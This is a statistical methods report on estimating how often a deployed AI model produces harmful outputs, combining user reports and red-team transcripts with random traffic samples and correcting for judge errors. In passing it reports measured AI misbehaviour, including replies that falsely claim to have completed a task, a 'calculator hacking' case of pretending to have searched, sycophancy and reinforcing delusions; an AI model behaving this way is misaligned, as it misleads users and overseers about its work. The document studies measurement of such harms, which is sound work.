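# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs by adjusting user reports and red-team data to a random sample of traffic

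## Two kinds of evidence about harmful outputs

The prevalence of harmful outputs is the share of a deployed AI model's replies that are harmful, within some defined body of traffic. Companies that run chatbots want this number but seldom have it, because nobody can read every conversation. They do have many harmful replies that users reported or testers deliberately provoked, but nobody knows how these relate to the traffic as a whole. Some companies also draw a smaller random sample from ordinary use, which represents the traffic but contains very few harmful replies.

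Survey statisticians have worked on a problem with the same structure since web surveys became popular in the early 2000s. They have answers to the question of interest from a large panel of internet volunteers. They also have a small survey of properly randomly selected people, which did not include that question but shows what the population looks like, and they use it to correct the panel's results. The arithmetic applies to model outputs almost unchanged, but it is harder to tell whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

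Rates of harmful output in this report are per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model in a conversation. A judge, usually another language model following written instructions, labels each turn harmful or harmless.

### Why the rate matters, and which rate

The number of user reports is a poor measure of how much harm people encounter. If reports double in a month, the model may have become worse, but the company may also have gained users or made the report button bigger. Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling the content people see and labelling how much of it breaks the rules, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Facebook compares this to air-quality monitoring, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. The sample also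 catches content that nobody detected or reported, which in some cases accounts for more exposure than content that was removed slowly. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so sampling turns is roughly equivalent to sampling views of posts.

The rate of harmful outputs can vary greatly with the unit counted. If ten people each hold ten conversations of ten turns, and one turn is harmful, the rate is one in 1,000 turns, one in 100 conversations or one in ten users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the definitions also differed: the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal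 thoughts. These figures all describe distress in users, not the rate of bad replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Comparing that figure with a rate per turn requires knowing how many turns the conversations had and how the harm clustered within them.

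The rates are small per turn. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured nine kinds of disallowed content in real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 turns for self-harm content to 110.2 for sexual content, with harassment at 63.4 and hate at 39.0. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for that later model. OpenAI revises its graders and forecasting pipeline between releases, so the model itself may account for only part of the fall in the harassment rate.

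If 20 in every 100,000 turns are harmful, a reviewer who reads turns at random will read about 5,000 for each harmful one. Rarer harms may not appear in the sample at all. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 3 per 100,000 or higher.

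The judge's errors add to the problem. In 100,000 turns with 20 harmful ones, a judge that catches every harmful turn and wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand would flag about 120 turns, about 100 of which would be harmless. OpenAI makes the same point using medical tests for rare diseases, and adds that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the rates it reports. Human experts also disagree, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health for the company agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Every prevalence figure therefore measures how often a particular judge labels outputs harmful.

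### Reports, ratings, attacks and donated chats

Statisticians call a collection a convenience sample when the chance of each item being selected is unknown. A developer may have several such samples, which differ in how the harmful turns were collected.

User reports are the most direct evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 accounts of psychological harm, some from the people affected and some from others who knew of it. Raters judged delusions to be present in 102 of them, and the study could then chart which chatbot behaviours occurred with which kinds of delusion. That analysis is valuable and doesn't require knowing the total number of conversations. Without that total, however, the 185 accounts are consistent with almost any prevalence.

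Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give a rough denominator, since the developer knows how many turns carried them, but few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, counted ratings on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%. The people who do press the buttons may not be rating harm. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants given scenarios with potentially harmful replies passed over the thumbs and looked in menus for a reporting option or a support link. Some wanted to raise the problem with the chatbot itself. More troublingly, Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's feedback data that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user drew thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. A developer who relied on thumbs-down to detect harm would therefore miss harmful conversations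 that users liked.

Red-team transcripts come from testers, human or automated, who try to make the model misbehave. They are the quickest way to learn whether a failure is possible and whether a fix holds, but on their own they are close to useless for estimating how often the failure happens in deployment. One reason is that the failure rate in red-team data depends on which model the attacks were designed to break. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower refusal rates for two older models on a fixed set of attacks and explains that the attacks were built to break earlier models.

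Developers also keep sets of hard prompts from real use, chosen because a model once answered them badly, and these have the same defect. Williams and colleagues compare rates on such prompts with rates in production. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content 16.9% of the time and disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time. In production, the rates were 13.7 per 100,000 turns for violent content and 110.2 per 100,000 for sexual content. The hard-prompt rates are too high by orders of magnitude, as expected, and here they also put the two categories in the wrong order.

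Donated chats are whole conversations that people hand over voluntarily. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They came through a survey, a support organisation and, in some cases, journalists who had already covered their stories, so there is no reason to expect the rate of harm in their logs to resemble the rate anywhere else. WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations, is less selected for harm because its contributors received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for the release of their chats, harmful or not. Even so, in the portion that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also withhold sensitive ones.

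### The random sample of traffic

A random sample of traffic is a probability sample, which means that every turn in the defined traffic had a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, explains that with random selection from the entire population and complete response, the sample matches the population on average for every variable, measured or not. This follows from the selection process, so the analyst needs no theory of what harmful turns look like or who complains about them.

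A random sample, however, gives rates only for the traffic it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations and analysed about 1.3 million of them, but only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, the enterprise product, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. A harm that occurs mostly in temporary chats would hardly show up in their rates, however large the sample.

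A random sample can provide both covariates and harm labels. Covariates are features available in both the random sample and the convenience sample. For each turn, the developer can usually record the product, the language and the length of the conversation with almost no effort, and a simple classifier can add the topic. Harm labels take more work because they require a careful judge and often a human check. The classic survey methods assume that the random sample has covariates but no labels, so it matters a great deal whether the developer's sample has labels.

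### Volunteer panels and the assumptions behind them

Commercial survey firms keep long lists of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, with or without a reward. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, notes that exactly how people come to join these opt-in panels is typically unknown. A reported output is much like a panel member. The turn corresponds to the person, the report to joining the panel, and the judge's label to the person's survey answer.

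Wu points out that a lopsided sample is not a problem in itself, since many good probability samples are lopsided by design. If a developer deliberately draws turns on sensitive topics at ten times the usual rate, it can remove the distortion by giving each of them a tenth of the weight. User reports can't be reweighted this way because nobody knows how likely each turn was to be reported. Those chances can't be estimated from the reports alone, however many there are, so the correction needs outside information about the population, which the random sample provides.

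It also needs assumptions. Write $x$ for a turn's covariates, $y$ for its harm label (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and $R=1$ if the turn enters the convenience sample. The two main assumptions fit on one line, which has to hold for every turn in the traffic:

$$P(R=1 \mid x, y) = P(R=1 \mid x) > 0$$

The equality is called ignorable selection. It means that among turns with the same covariates, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to enter the convenience sample. If that holds, the share of harmful turns among, say, Spanish-language medical conversations is the same in the convenience sample as in the traffic, apart from chance, so the analyst can use the sample's share to estimate the traffic's. Mercer's version of the requirement is that the analyst has measured every variable related to both inclusion and the outcome. The equality looks doubtful for user reports, since people tend to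 report a reply because it is harmful.

The inequality is called positivity, and it requires every kind of turn to have some chance of being included. Wu separates gaps that do little damage from fatal ones. A survey that recruits at shopping centres misses everyone who stayed at home that week, but if the visitors are close to a random subset of the city, everyone still had a chance. A chatbot user who happened to be too busy to report is a similar case. A survey that requires an email address gives people without one no chance, and there is no simple fix. Users of a product with no report button are in the same position. Red-team transcripts fit the requirement even less well, because a tester's invented conversation was never part of the traffic.

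Calibration to a probability sample means changing the weights of the units in the convenience sample until their weighted covariates match totals that the probability sample supplies. Suppose 60% of the turns in a convenience sample are on sensitive topics, while the random sample puts the share in traffic at 10%. Each sensitive turn then gets a weight of one sixth and each ordinary turn a weight of 2.25, and the weighted mix comes out at 10 to 90. The weights repair the mix of topics. They leave the mix of harmful and harmless turns within a topic as it was, which is why ignorable selection matters so much. ("Regression calibration", despite the name, is a different technique, which corrects for errors in the measurement of covariates.)

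### A week of traffic

We use an invented week of traffic so that we can check each method against a known answer. The model produces 10,000,000 turns that week, and topic is the only covariate.

| Topic | Turns | Harmful turns | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,000,000 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

The true prevalence is 20 harmful turns per 100,000. A sensitive turn is nine times as likely to be harmful as an ordinary one, but half of all harmful turns occur in ordinary conversation, where fewer people look for them.

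The developer cannot see this table. It has the turns users chose to report that week, each with a topic and a harm label, and a random sample of traffic. The sample shows that about a tenth of traffic is on sensitive topics, and it may or may not have harm labels. Can the developer recover the 20 from the reports and the sample together?

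## What a random sample of traffic can measure on its own

A developer can estimate the rate of harmful turns without any user reports by labeling a random sample and dividing the number of harmful turns by the number of turns drawn. This doesn't require assuming ignorable selection. In practice, the list of turns the developer samples from may leave out part of the traffic. A sample large enough to contain many harmful turns is also too large for people to read, so the developer has to rely on an automated judge that makes mistakes.

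### Listing, drawing and labelling the turns

The developer starts with a list of every turn it could sample, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. For a chatbot, this is a log of replies over a fixed period, excluding any the developer is not allowed or not able to read. Each turn on the list gets a random number, and the turns with the 100,000 smallest numbers form the sample. A computer can do this as replies arrive, because it only has to store the 100,000 turns with the smallest numbers so far. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a sample this way every day, though it gives suspect posts a higher chance of selection. The judge then labels each turn in the sample.

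Williams and colleagues followed the same steps for ChatGPT. They used GPT-5 Thinking at a high reasoning setting as the judge, with separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It labelled only the final assistant turn of each sampled conversation.

A random sample represents only the turns on the list it was drawn from. OpenAI's list had the gaps described in the previous section, from temporary chats to the API. File attachments were one of these gaps, because the processing pipeline couldn't handle them. The study also covered only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, not the faster ones. OpenAI separately sampled about 120,000 Codex sessions, but only from its own employees, and only from work for which it had the full state of the code.

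Such gaps can shift the estimate by more than sampling error does. In the invented week, suppose that 2,000,000 of the 10,000,000 turns took place in temporary chats, and that these contained 800 of the 2,000 harmful turns. The remaining 8,000,000 turns have a prevalence of 15 per 100,000. A sample of these turns will estimate that rate, however large the sample is, while the true rate for the whole week is 20 per 100,000. This kind of imbalance is plausible because people have a reason to use temporary chats when they ask about something shameful or illegal, but a sample that excludes those chats can't reveal it.

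A random sample measures the rate only for the dates it covers. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026, starting a week after release. When they looked at earlier models week by week, a misbehaviour's rate typically varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of that variation. Because rates vary this much, a developer who wants to credit a new model with an improvement needs at least two samples from before the release and two from after.

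The developer must also decide whether to measure the rate of all harmful outputs or only of those that reach a user, since a filter may block a harmful reply before anyone reads it. Both rates are legitimate, but they measure different things and require labeling different text. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI notes that its forecasts describe the model's own outputs, without the other safeguards, and that it expects lower rates in the product.

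### How precise the estimate is

For a random sample of $n$ turns from traffic with prevalence $p$, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $p$ is 20 per 100,000 and $n$ is 100,000, the standard error is 4.5 per 100,000. A sample with 20 harmful turns gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 31 per 100,000. The interval extends further above 20 than below it because the distribution of such small counts is skewed.

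The precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful turns the sample contains. The total amount of traffic makes almost no difference, so 100,000 labels would work about as well for ten billion turns as for ten million.

| Turns labelled | Expected harmful turns | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.4 to 72 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 12 to 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 17 to 23 |

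A developer can tell from an interval of 12 to 31 that the problem is neither negligible nor enormous, but the interval is much less useful for following a trend. If the true rate rises from 20 to 30 between two weeks, and the developer labels 100,000 turns in each, the standard error of the difference is about 7, so a rise of 10 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, the developer would need about 390,000 labelled turns in each week.

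Pinterest does better with fewer labels. Its system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day, depending on the policy, and averages over seven days, which divides the standard error by about 2.6. Dobi and colleagues report that it can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Part of this sensitivity comes from sampling suspect posts more often, and the company keeps its absolute rates confidential, so the figures don't transfer directly to a chatbot.

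Breaking the rate down by topic also makes the estimates less precise. Of the 100,000 turns, about 10,000 will be on sensitive topics and about 10 of those will be harmful, which gives an interval of 48 to 184 per 100,000 around a true rate of 100. The 90,000 ordinary turns will also contain about 10 harmful ones, which gives an interval of 5 to 20 per 100,000 around a true rate of 11.1. The sample can show that sensitive turns are riskier, but not whether they are three times or thirty times as risky.

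These calculations assume that the developer samples turns separately. Sampling whole conversations is often easier, but harmful turns tend to cluster in the same conversations. Suppose the sample consists of 10,000 conversations of ten turns each, and each conversation with any harmful turns has five. The 20 harmful turns then come from only four conversations, and the interval widens to about 5 to 51 per 100,000. Labelling one turn from each conversation avoids this problem.

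A random sample can also put a limit on harms that nobody has named yet. Williams and colleagues wanted to test whether any new kind of misalignment occurred in ChatGPT traffic above some stated rate. They assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten such behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold $\theta_\star$ is then the lowest rate that satisfies

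$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta_\star) < 10\big) \le 0.005$$

The threshold is about 2.9 per 100,000, the rate at which a behaviour would appear 20 times in the sample on average. Sheahan and Carroll's simpler rule, which requires a 95% chance of at least one appearance, would give about 0.4 per 100,000 for the same sample. The stricter threshold is nearly seven times as high because an auditor is unlikely to recognise a new pattern from a single odd reply.

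The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for this is one past case, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The audit would have caught this in GPT-5.1 before release, but Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. They also acknowledge that sampling can miss very rare behaviours. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

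### Published rates and their units

Companies have begun to publish prevalence figures, but with different denominators. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures come from the same post on sensitive conversations as the previous section's figures on suicide and psychosis. OpenAI gives no sample size or interval for any of these rates, and warns that they may change materially as definitions and methods improve.

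Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million claude.ai conversations at random and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier found that about 6% of them, roughly 38,000, asked for personal guidance. In 9% of those, Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for spirituality.

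Sharma and colleagues took their Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The table shows all these figures on one scale, along with some of the rates Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

| Source | Event | Unit | Per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 150 |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 50 |
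| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 70 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 10 |
| Williams and colleagues | Reply reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Assistant turns | 5.2 |
| Williams and colleagues | Reply encourages harmful dependence on the model | Assistant turns | 32.1 |
| Williams and colleagues | Reply falsely claims to have completed the task | Assistant turns | 259.1 |
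| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | 76 |
| Anthropic | Sycophantic behaviour | Conversations seeking guidance | 9,000 |

Dividing one of these rows by another doesn't give a valid failure rate, because the figures come from different models, judges and definitions, about five months apart. Dividing 5.2 by 10, for example, would suggest that ChatGPT reinforces the user's beliefs in reply to about half of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania. The same division for dependence would give an impossible failure rate of more than 100%, because GPT-5.4 encouraged dependence in 32 of every 100,000 turns, while OpenAI had earlier found signs of attachment in only 30 of every 100,000 messages.

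The 9% rate for sycophancy looks much higher than the others mainly because it is calculated over a narrower set of conversations. Sycophantic guidance makes up about 0.5% of all 639,000 conversations. Keeping one conversation per user also changes what the figure describes, since someone who talks to Claude every day counts the same as someone who tried it once.

When counts are small, a difference of a few replies can produce a large percentage change. Williams and colleagues measured extremist content at 2.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2, a fall of 60%. They had about 200,000 conversations for each model, so the number of flagged replies fell from about four to about two.

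### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the calculations have treated the judge's labels as the truth. Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence, $r$ the judge's recall, which is the share of harmful turns that it flags, and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of harmless turns that it flags. Flagged turns come either from the harmful turns or from the harmless ones, so the measured rate $m$ is

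$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Take a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05%. Among 100,000 turns it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 50 of the 99,980 harmless ones, so a true prevalence of 20 reads as 68. If the developer knows $r$ and $f$, it can solve the equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

Subtracting the 50 false flags leaves 18, and dividing by 0.8995 gives back 20. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The correction fails if $r$ equals $f$, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless turns equally often, and its labels contain no information about which turns are harmful.

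When harm is rare, false positives matter far more than misses. Dobi and colleagues show that the relative error in the measured rate is roughly $f/\theta - (1 - r + f)$. In the example, false positives add 250% and misses subtract 10%. Even if the judge caught only half of the harmful turns, the measured rate would still be 60 per 100,000. The two errors cancel when the true prevalence is $f/(1-r+f)$, which is about 500 per 100,000 here. Below that, the measured rate is too high. All 20 of the rates measured for GPT-5.4 are below 500 per 100,000, so all of them would be too high if OpenAI's judges had error rates like these.

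The correction is equally sensitive to $f$. Suppose the judge reports 68. If the developer believes that $f$ is 0.05%, the corrected prevalence is 20. At 0.04% it is 31, at 0.06% it is 9, and at 0.07% it is negative, which is impossible. An error in recall matters much less. Using 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the corrected prevalence only from 20 to 22.5.

Estimating $f$ precisely takes a lot of human labour. If people check 10,000 harmless turns, they'll find about five that the judge wrongly flagged. The standard error of $f$ is then about 22 per 100,000, which is larger than the prevalence the developer is trying to measure. Reducing it to 5 per 100,000 takes about 200,000 harmless turns. Dobi and colleagues therefore size their validation budgets around the negatives. They leave the published metric uncorrected until the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change they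 want to detect, or until $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, $f$ is well above that tenth, at nearly three quarters of the measured rate.

If people are going to label that many turns anyway, they could just count the harmful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a corrected judge beats a human count that uses the same number of human labels. By their formula, the human count is more precise in the invented week. With 100,000 human labels, its standard error is 4.5 per 100,000. If the developer instead uses those labels to estimate $r$ and $f$, and then runs the judge on unlimited traffic, the standard error is about 8. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the items are positive, and harmful outputs are much rarer than that. Even on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two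 models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested did better than human labels alone.

Reviewers can do less work by reading the flagged turns first. In the example, they would read only 68 turns and confirm 18. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses this approach to measure how often users abuse chatbots. A word list and a moderation model together flagged 3.00% of user turns. In an audit, 39.5% of the turns flagged only by the word list were genuine cases, compared with 35.0% of those flagged by both and 8.1% of those flagged only by the moderation model. Applying these shares lowered the rate to 0.90%.

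This removes the false positives but leaves out the harmful turns that the detectors missed. In the example, two of the 99,932 unflagged turns are harmful. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them will probably find neither, and finding none is still compatible with a rate of up to 30 per 100,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnant women, faced both problems. Correcting for classifier errors across all reports would have been meaningless, because at a prevalence near one in a thousand the false positives outnumber the real cases. It therefore corrected only the reports that an initial search had picked out, where positives were about a thousand times as common. It screened the rest separately, and it warns that one chance finding there can change a year's rate severalfold.

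No correction helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions for customers and had a recall of about 0.2. In one batch with real failures, the judge raised no flags, so the formula had nothing to scale up. The study also warns that its recall figure is the share of failure patterns the judge caught, whereas the formula needs the share of individual failing turns it caught, and the two can differ widely.

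### Where the error rates come from

A judge makes more mistakes on some material than on other material, so $r$ and $f$ are averages that depend on which turns the developer checks. Suppose that the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless sensitive turns but only 0.022% of harmless ordinary ones. With a tenth of the traffic on sensitive topics, the average is the 0.05% used above. If the developer instead checks the judge on a validation set in which half the turns are sensitive, perhaps because those seemed the most important to get right, they will find an $f$ of about 0.16%. That is more than double the measured rate of 0.068%, so the corrected prevalence will be about minus 100 per 100,000.

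We therefore need to estimate $r$ and $f$ on a random subsample of the same traffic. Dobi and colleagues make this argument for Pinterest, where posts with high risk scores or large audiences may also be harder to judge. They draw the validation items from the daily random sample and weight them the same way. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, researchers protected privacy by checking the judge by hand only on a small set of conversations that users had submitted through the feedback button. These conversations were a convenience sample, so the judge's error rate on them may not hold for the study's random sample of traffic.

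Some recent results are more encouraging about validation data whose share of positives differs from the test set's. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set in which half the items were positive, and varied the positive share of the validation set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the alternatives they tried became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) repeated the test and confirmed the advantage. It also found that when the shares matched, a method using the judge's numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels needed far fewer human labels for the same precision.

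$r$ and $f$ describe harmful and harmless turns separately, so adding more harmful turns to the validation set doesn't change either one. It does raise the share of flags that are correct. For the example judge, that share is 26% in the traffic but would be 99.9% in a validation set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless turns. A developer that multiplied its 68 by 99.9% would wrongly conclude that the judge needed almost no correction.

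This is useful for rare harms, because a developer can fill a validation set with known harmful turns to measure recall. But the result holds only if the judge is as likely to flag a harmful turn in the validation set as one in the traffic, and likewise for harmless turns. The set with too many sensitive topics does not meet this condition. Both tests also used data in which about half the items were positive, where a small error in $f$ hardly matters.

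*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a correction wrongly assumes that a judge has the same error rates for two models. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models enlarged the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval was too wide to be useful.

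Fiedler recommends reporting $r - f$, the denominator of the correction, for each model, and treating a low value or a large difference between models as a warning. That suits benchmarks, but it would miss the main danger with rare harms. In the invented week, $r - f$ is high, at almost 0.9, but the raw rate is still more than three times too high. Suppose a new model's writing style raises the judge's false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.07%, while true prevalence stays at 20. The value of $r - f$ barely changes, but the measured rate rises to 88. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 42, so the developer would report that harm had doubled. Pinterest guards against this by sending a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. When an alert fires, it labels the same items again and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

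## Adjusting the convenience sample to match the traffic

Suppose the developer has labelled its user reports for harm but knows only covariates, such as topic, for the turns in its random sample. This is the classic survey setting. It could arise if, for example, privacy rules let reviewers read only the conversations that users submitted.

Four standard methods combine the two samples. Calibration weighting and propensity weighting give each report a weight so that the weighted reports resemble the traffic. Mass imputation uses the reports to predict the missing labels in the random sample. The doubly robust estimator combines weights with predictions. All four methods depend on ignorable selection and positivity.

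Both conditions hold in this version of the invented week. Users report 1% of sensitive turns and 0.1% of ordinary turns, and within each topic they report harmful and harmless turns at the same rate. Real users probably don't behave like this, but the example shows how well the methods work when their main assumption is true.

| Topic | Turns in traffic | Reports | Harmful reports | Harmful per 100,000 reports |
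|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,000,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 11.1 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 19,000 | 11 | 58 |

Within each topic, the reports have the same rate of harm as the traffic. The reports' overall rate of 58 is nearly three times the true rate of 20, because sensitive turns make up 53% of the reports but only 10% of the traffic. The developer also has a random sample of 100,000 turns, of which 10,000 are on sensitive topics.

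### Calibration weighting

For calibration, the analyst needs the covariates and labels of the reports, and the total of each covariate in the traffic. The result is a weight $w_i$ for every report. Write $C$ for the convenience sample, $S$ for the random sample, and $d_i$ for the number of turns in the traffic that a randomly sampled turn represents, which is 100 here. The weights have to satisfy

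$$\sum_{i\in C} w_i x_i = \sum_{i\in S} d_i x_i$$

The covariates $x_i$ include a constant 1, so the weights also add up to the total number of turns. The estimated prevalence is the weighted share of reports that are harmful.

With topic as the only covariate, each sensitive report gets a weight of 100 and each ordinary report a weight of 1,000. The 10 harmful sensitive reports represent 1,000 turns, and the one harmful ordinary report represents another 1,000. That makes 2,000 harmful turns in 10,000,000, or 20 per 100,000.

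With several covariates, many sets of weights satisfy the equation, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. Raking corrects one covariate at a time and repeats until all of them match. Suppose 9,000 of the reports come from long conversations, 6,000 of them on sensitive topics, and long conversations make up 40% of the traffic. After the correction for topic, long conversations have 36% of the total weight. Multiplying their weights by 1.11 and all other weights by 0.94 brings this to 40%, but raises the share for sensitive topics from 10% to 10.4%. A second correction for topic lowers the share for long conversations to 39.9%, and after a few more rounds both covariates match.

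The generalized regression estimator instead chooses the weights that differ least from equal weights, measured by squared differences. This is equivalent to correcting the raw rate with a linear regression of harm on the covariates:

$$\hat\mu_{GREG} = \bar y_C + (\bar x_S - \bar x_C)^{\mathsf T}\hat\beta$$

Here $\bar y_C$ is the raw rate among the reports, $\bar x_S$ and $\bar x_C$ are the average covariates in the random sample and the reports, and $\hat\beta$ is the vector of regression slopes. In the invented week, the harm rate is 88.9 per 100,000 higher for sensitive reports than for ordinary ones. The sensitive share is 10% in the random sample and 52.6% among the reports, so the correction is $-0.426 \times 88.9$, or about $-37.9$. Adding that to the raw rate of 57.9 gives 20 again. With more covariates, regression and raking can give different estimates, and regression can give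 some reports negative weights, which raking never does.

Whether calibration is correct also depends on how the covariates combine. Raking on topic and length is correct if each covariate multiplies the chance of a report by its own factor. Both forms of calibration are also correct if each covariate adds its own amount to the rate of harm. If harm is concentrated in long conversations on sensitive topics, and users report those conversations at an unusual rate, matching topic and length separately can leave too many or too few of them in the weighted sample. The developer can instead calibrate on all four combinations of topic and length, but then it has even fewer harmful reports in each group.

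### Propensity weighting

A more direct approach is to estimate the chance $\pi_i$ that a turn with covariates $x_i$ enters the convenience sample, and weight each report by $1/\pi_i$. A report from a group in which users report one turn in 1,000 then counts as 1,000 turns. The estimated prevalence is

$$\hat\mu_{IPW} = \frac{\sum_{i\in C} y_i/\hat\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in C} 1/\hat\pi_i}$$

The difficult part is estimating $\pi_i$, which the reports alone can't reveal. If the developer had covariates for all $N$ turns in the traffic, it could fit an ordinary logistic regression of reporting on the covariates, with parameters $\theta$. The log-likelihood would be

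$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i\in C}\log\frac{\pi(x_i,\theta)}{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)\}$$

The first sum requires only the reports. The second is a total over the whole traffic, and a random sample can estimate totals. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, therefore replaced it with a weighted sum over the random sample:

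$$\ell^*(\theta)=\sum_{i\in C}\log\frac{\pi(x_i,\theta)}{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)}+\sum_{i\in S}d_i\log\{1-\pi(x_i,\theta)\}$$

They call this a pseudo-likelihood. For a logistic model, it is at its maximum when

$$\sum_{i\in C}x_i=\sum_{i\in S}d_i\,\pi(x_i,\theta)\,x_i$$

The equation requires the propensity model to predict as many reports of each kind as the developer received. The random sample contains 10,000 sensitive turns, each representing 100 turns of traffic, for a total of 1,000,000. A propensity of 1% therefore predicts the 10,000 sensitive reports received. For ordinary turns, the propensity is 9,000 out of 9,000,000, or 0.1%. The weights are the inverses of these propensities, 100 and 1,000, the same as in calibration.

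Calibration can also be used to estimate the propensities. Wu describes a valid method that chooses $\theta$ so that the weights $1/\pi(x_i,\theta)$ satisfy the calibration equation. This method requires only the totals of the covariates, not their values for individual turns in the random sample. A developer can take exact totals for covariates such as product and language from its logs, so it needs the random sample only for covariates such as topic.

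Propensity weighting requires the model for $\pi$ to be correct, and it can be unstable when some propensities are very small. Suppose one product has 100,000 turns a week and users report only one of them. That report gets a weight of 100,000. If the reported turn is harmful, it adds about 1,000 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 20 per 100,000.

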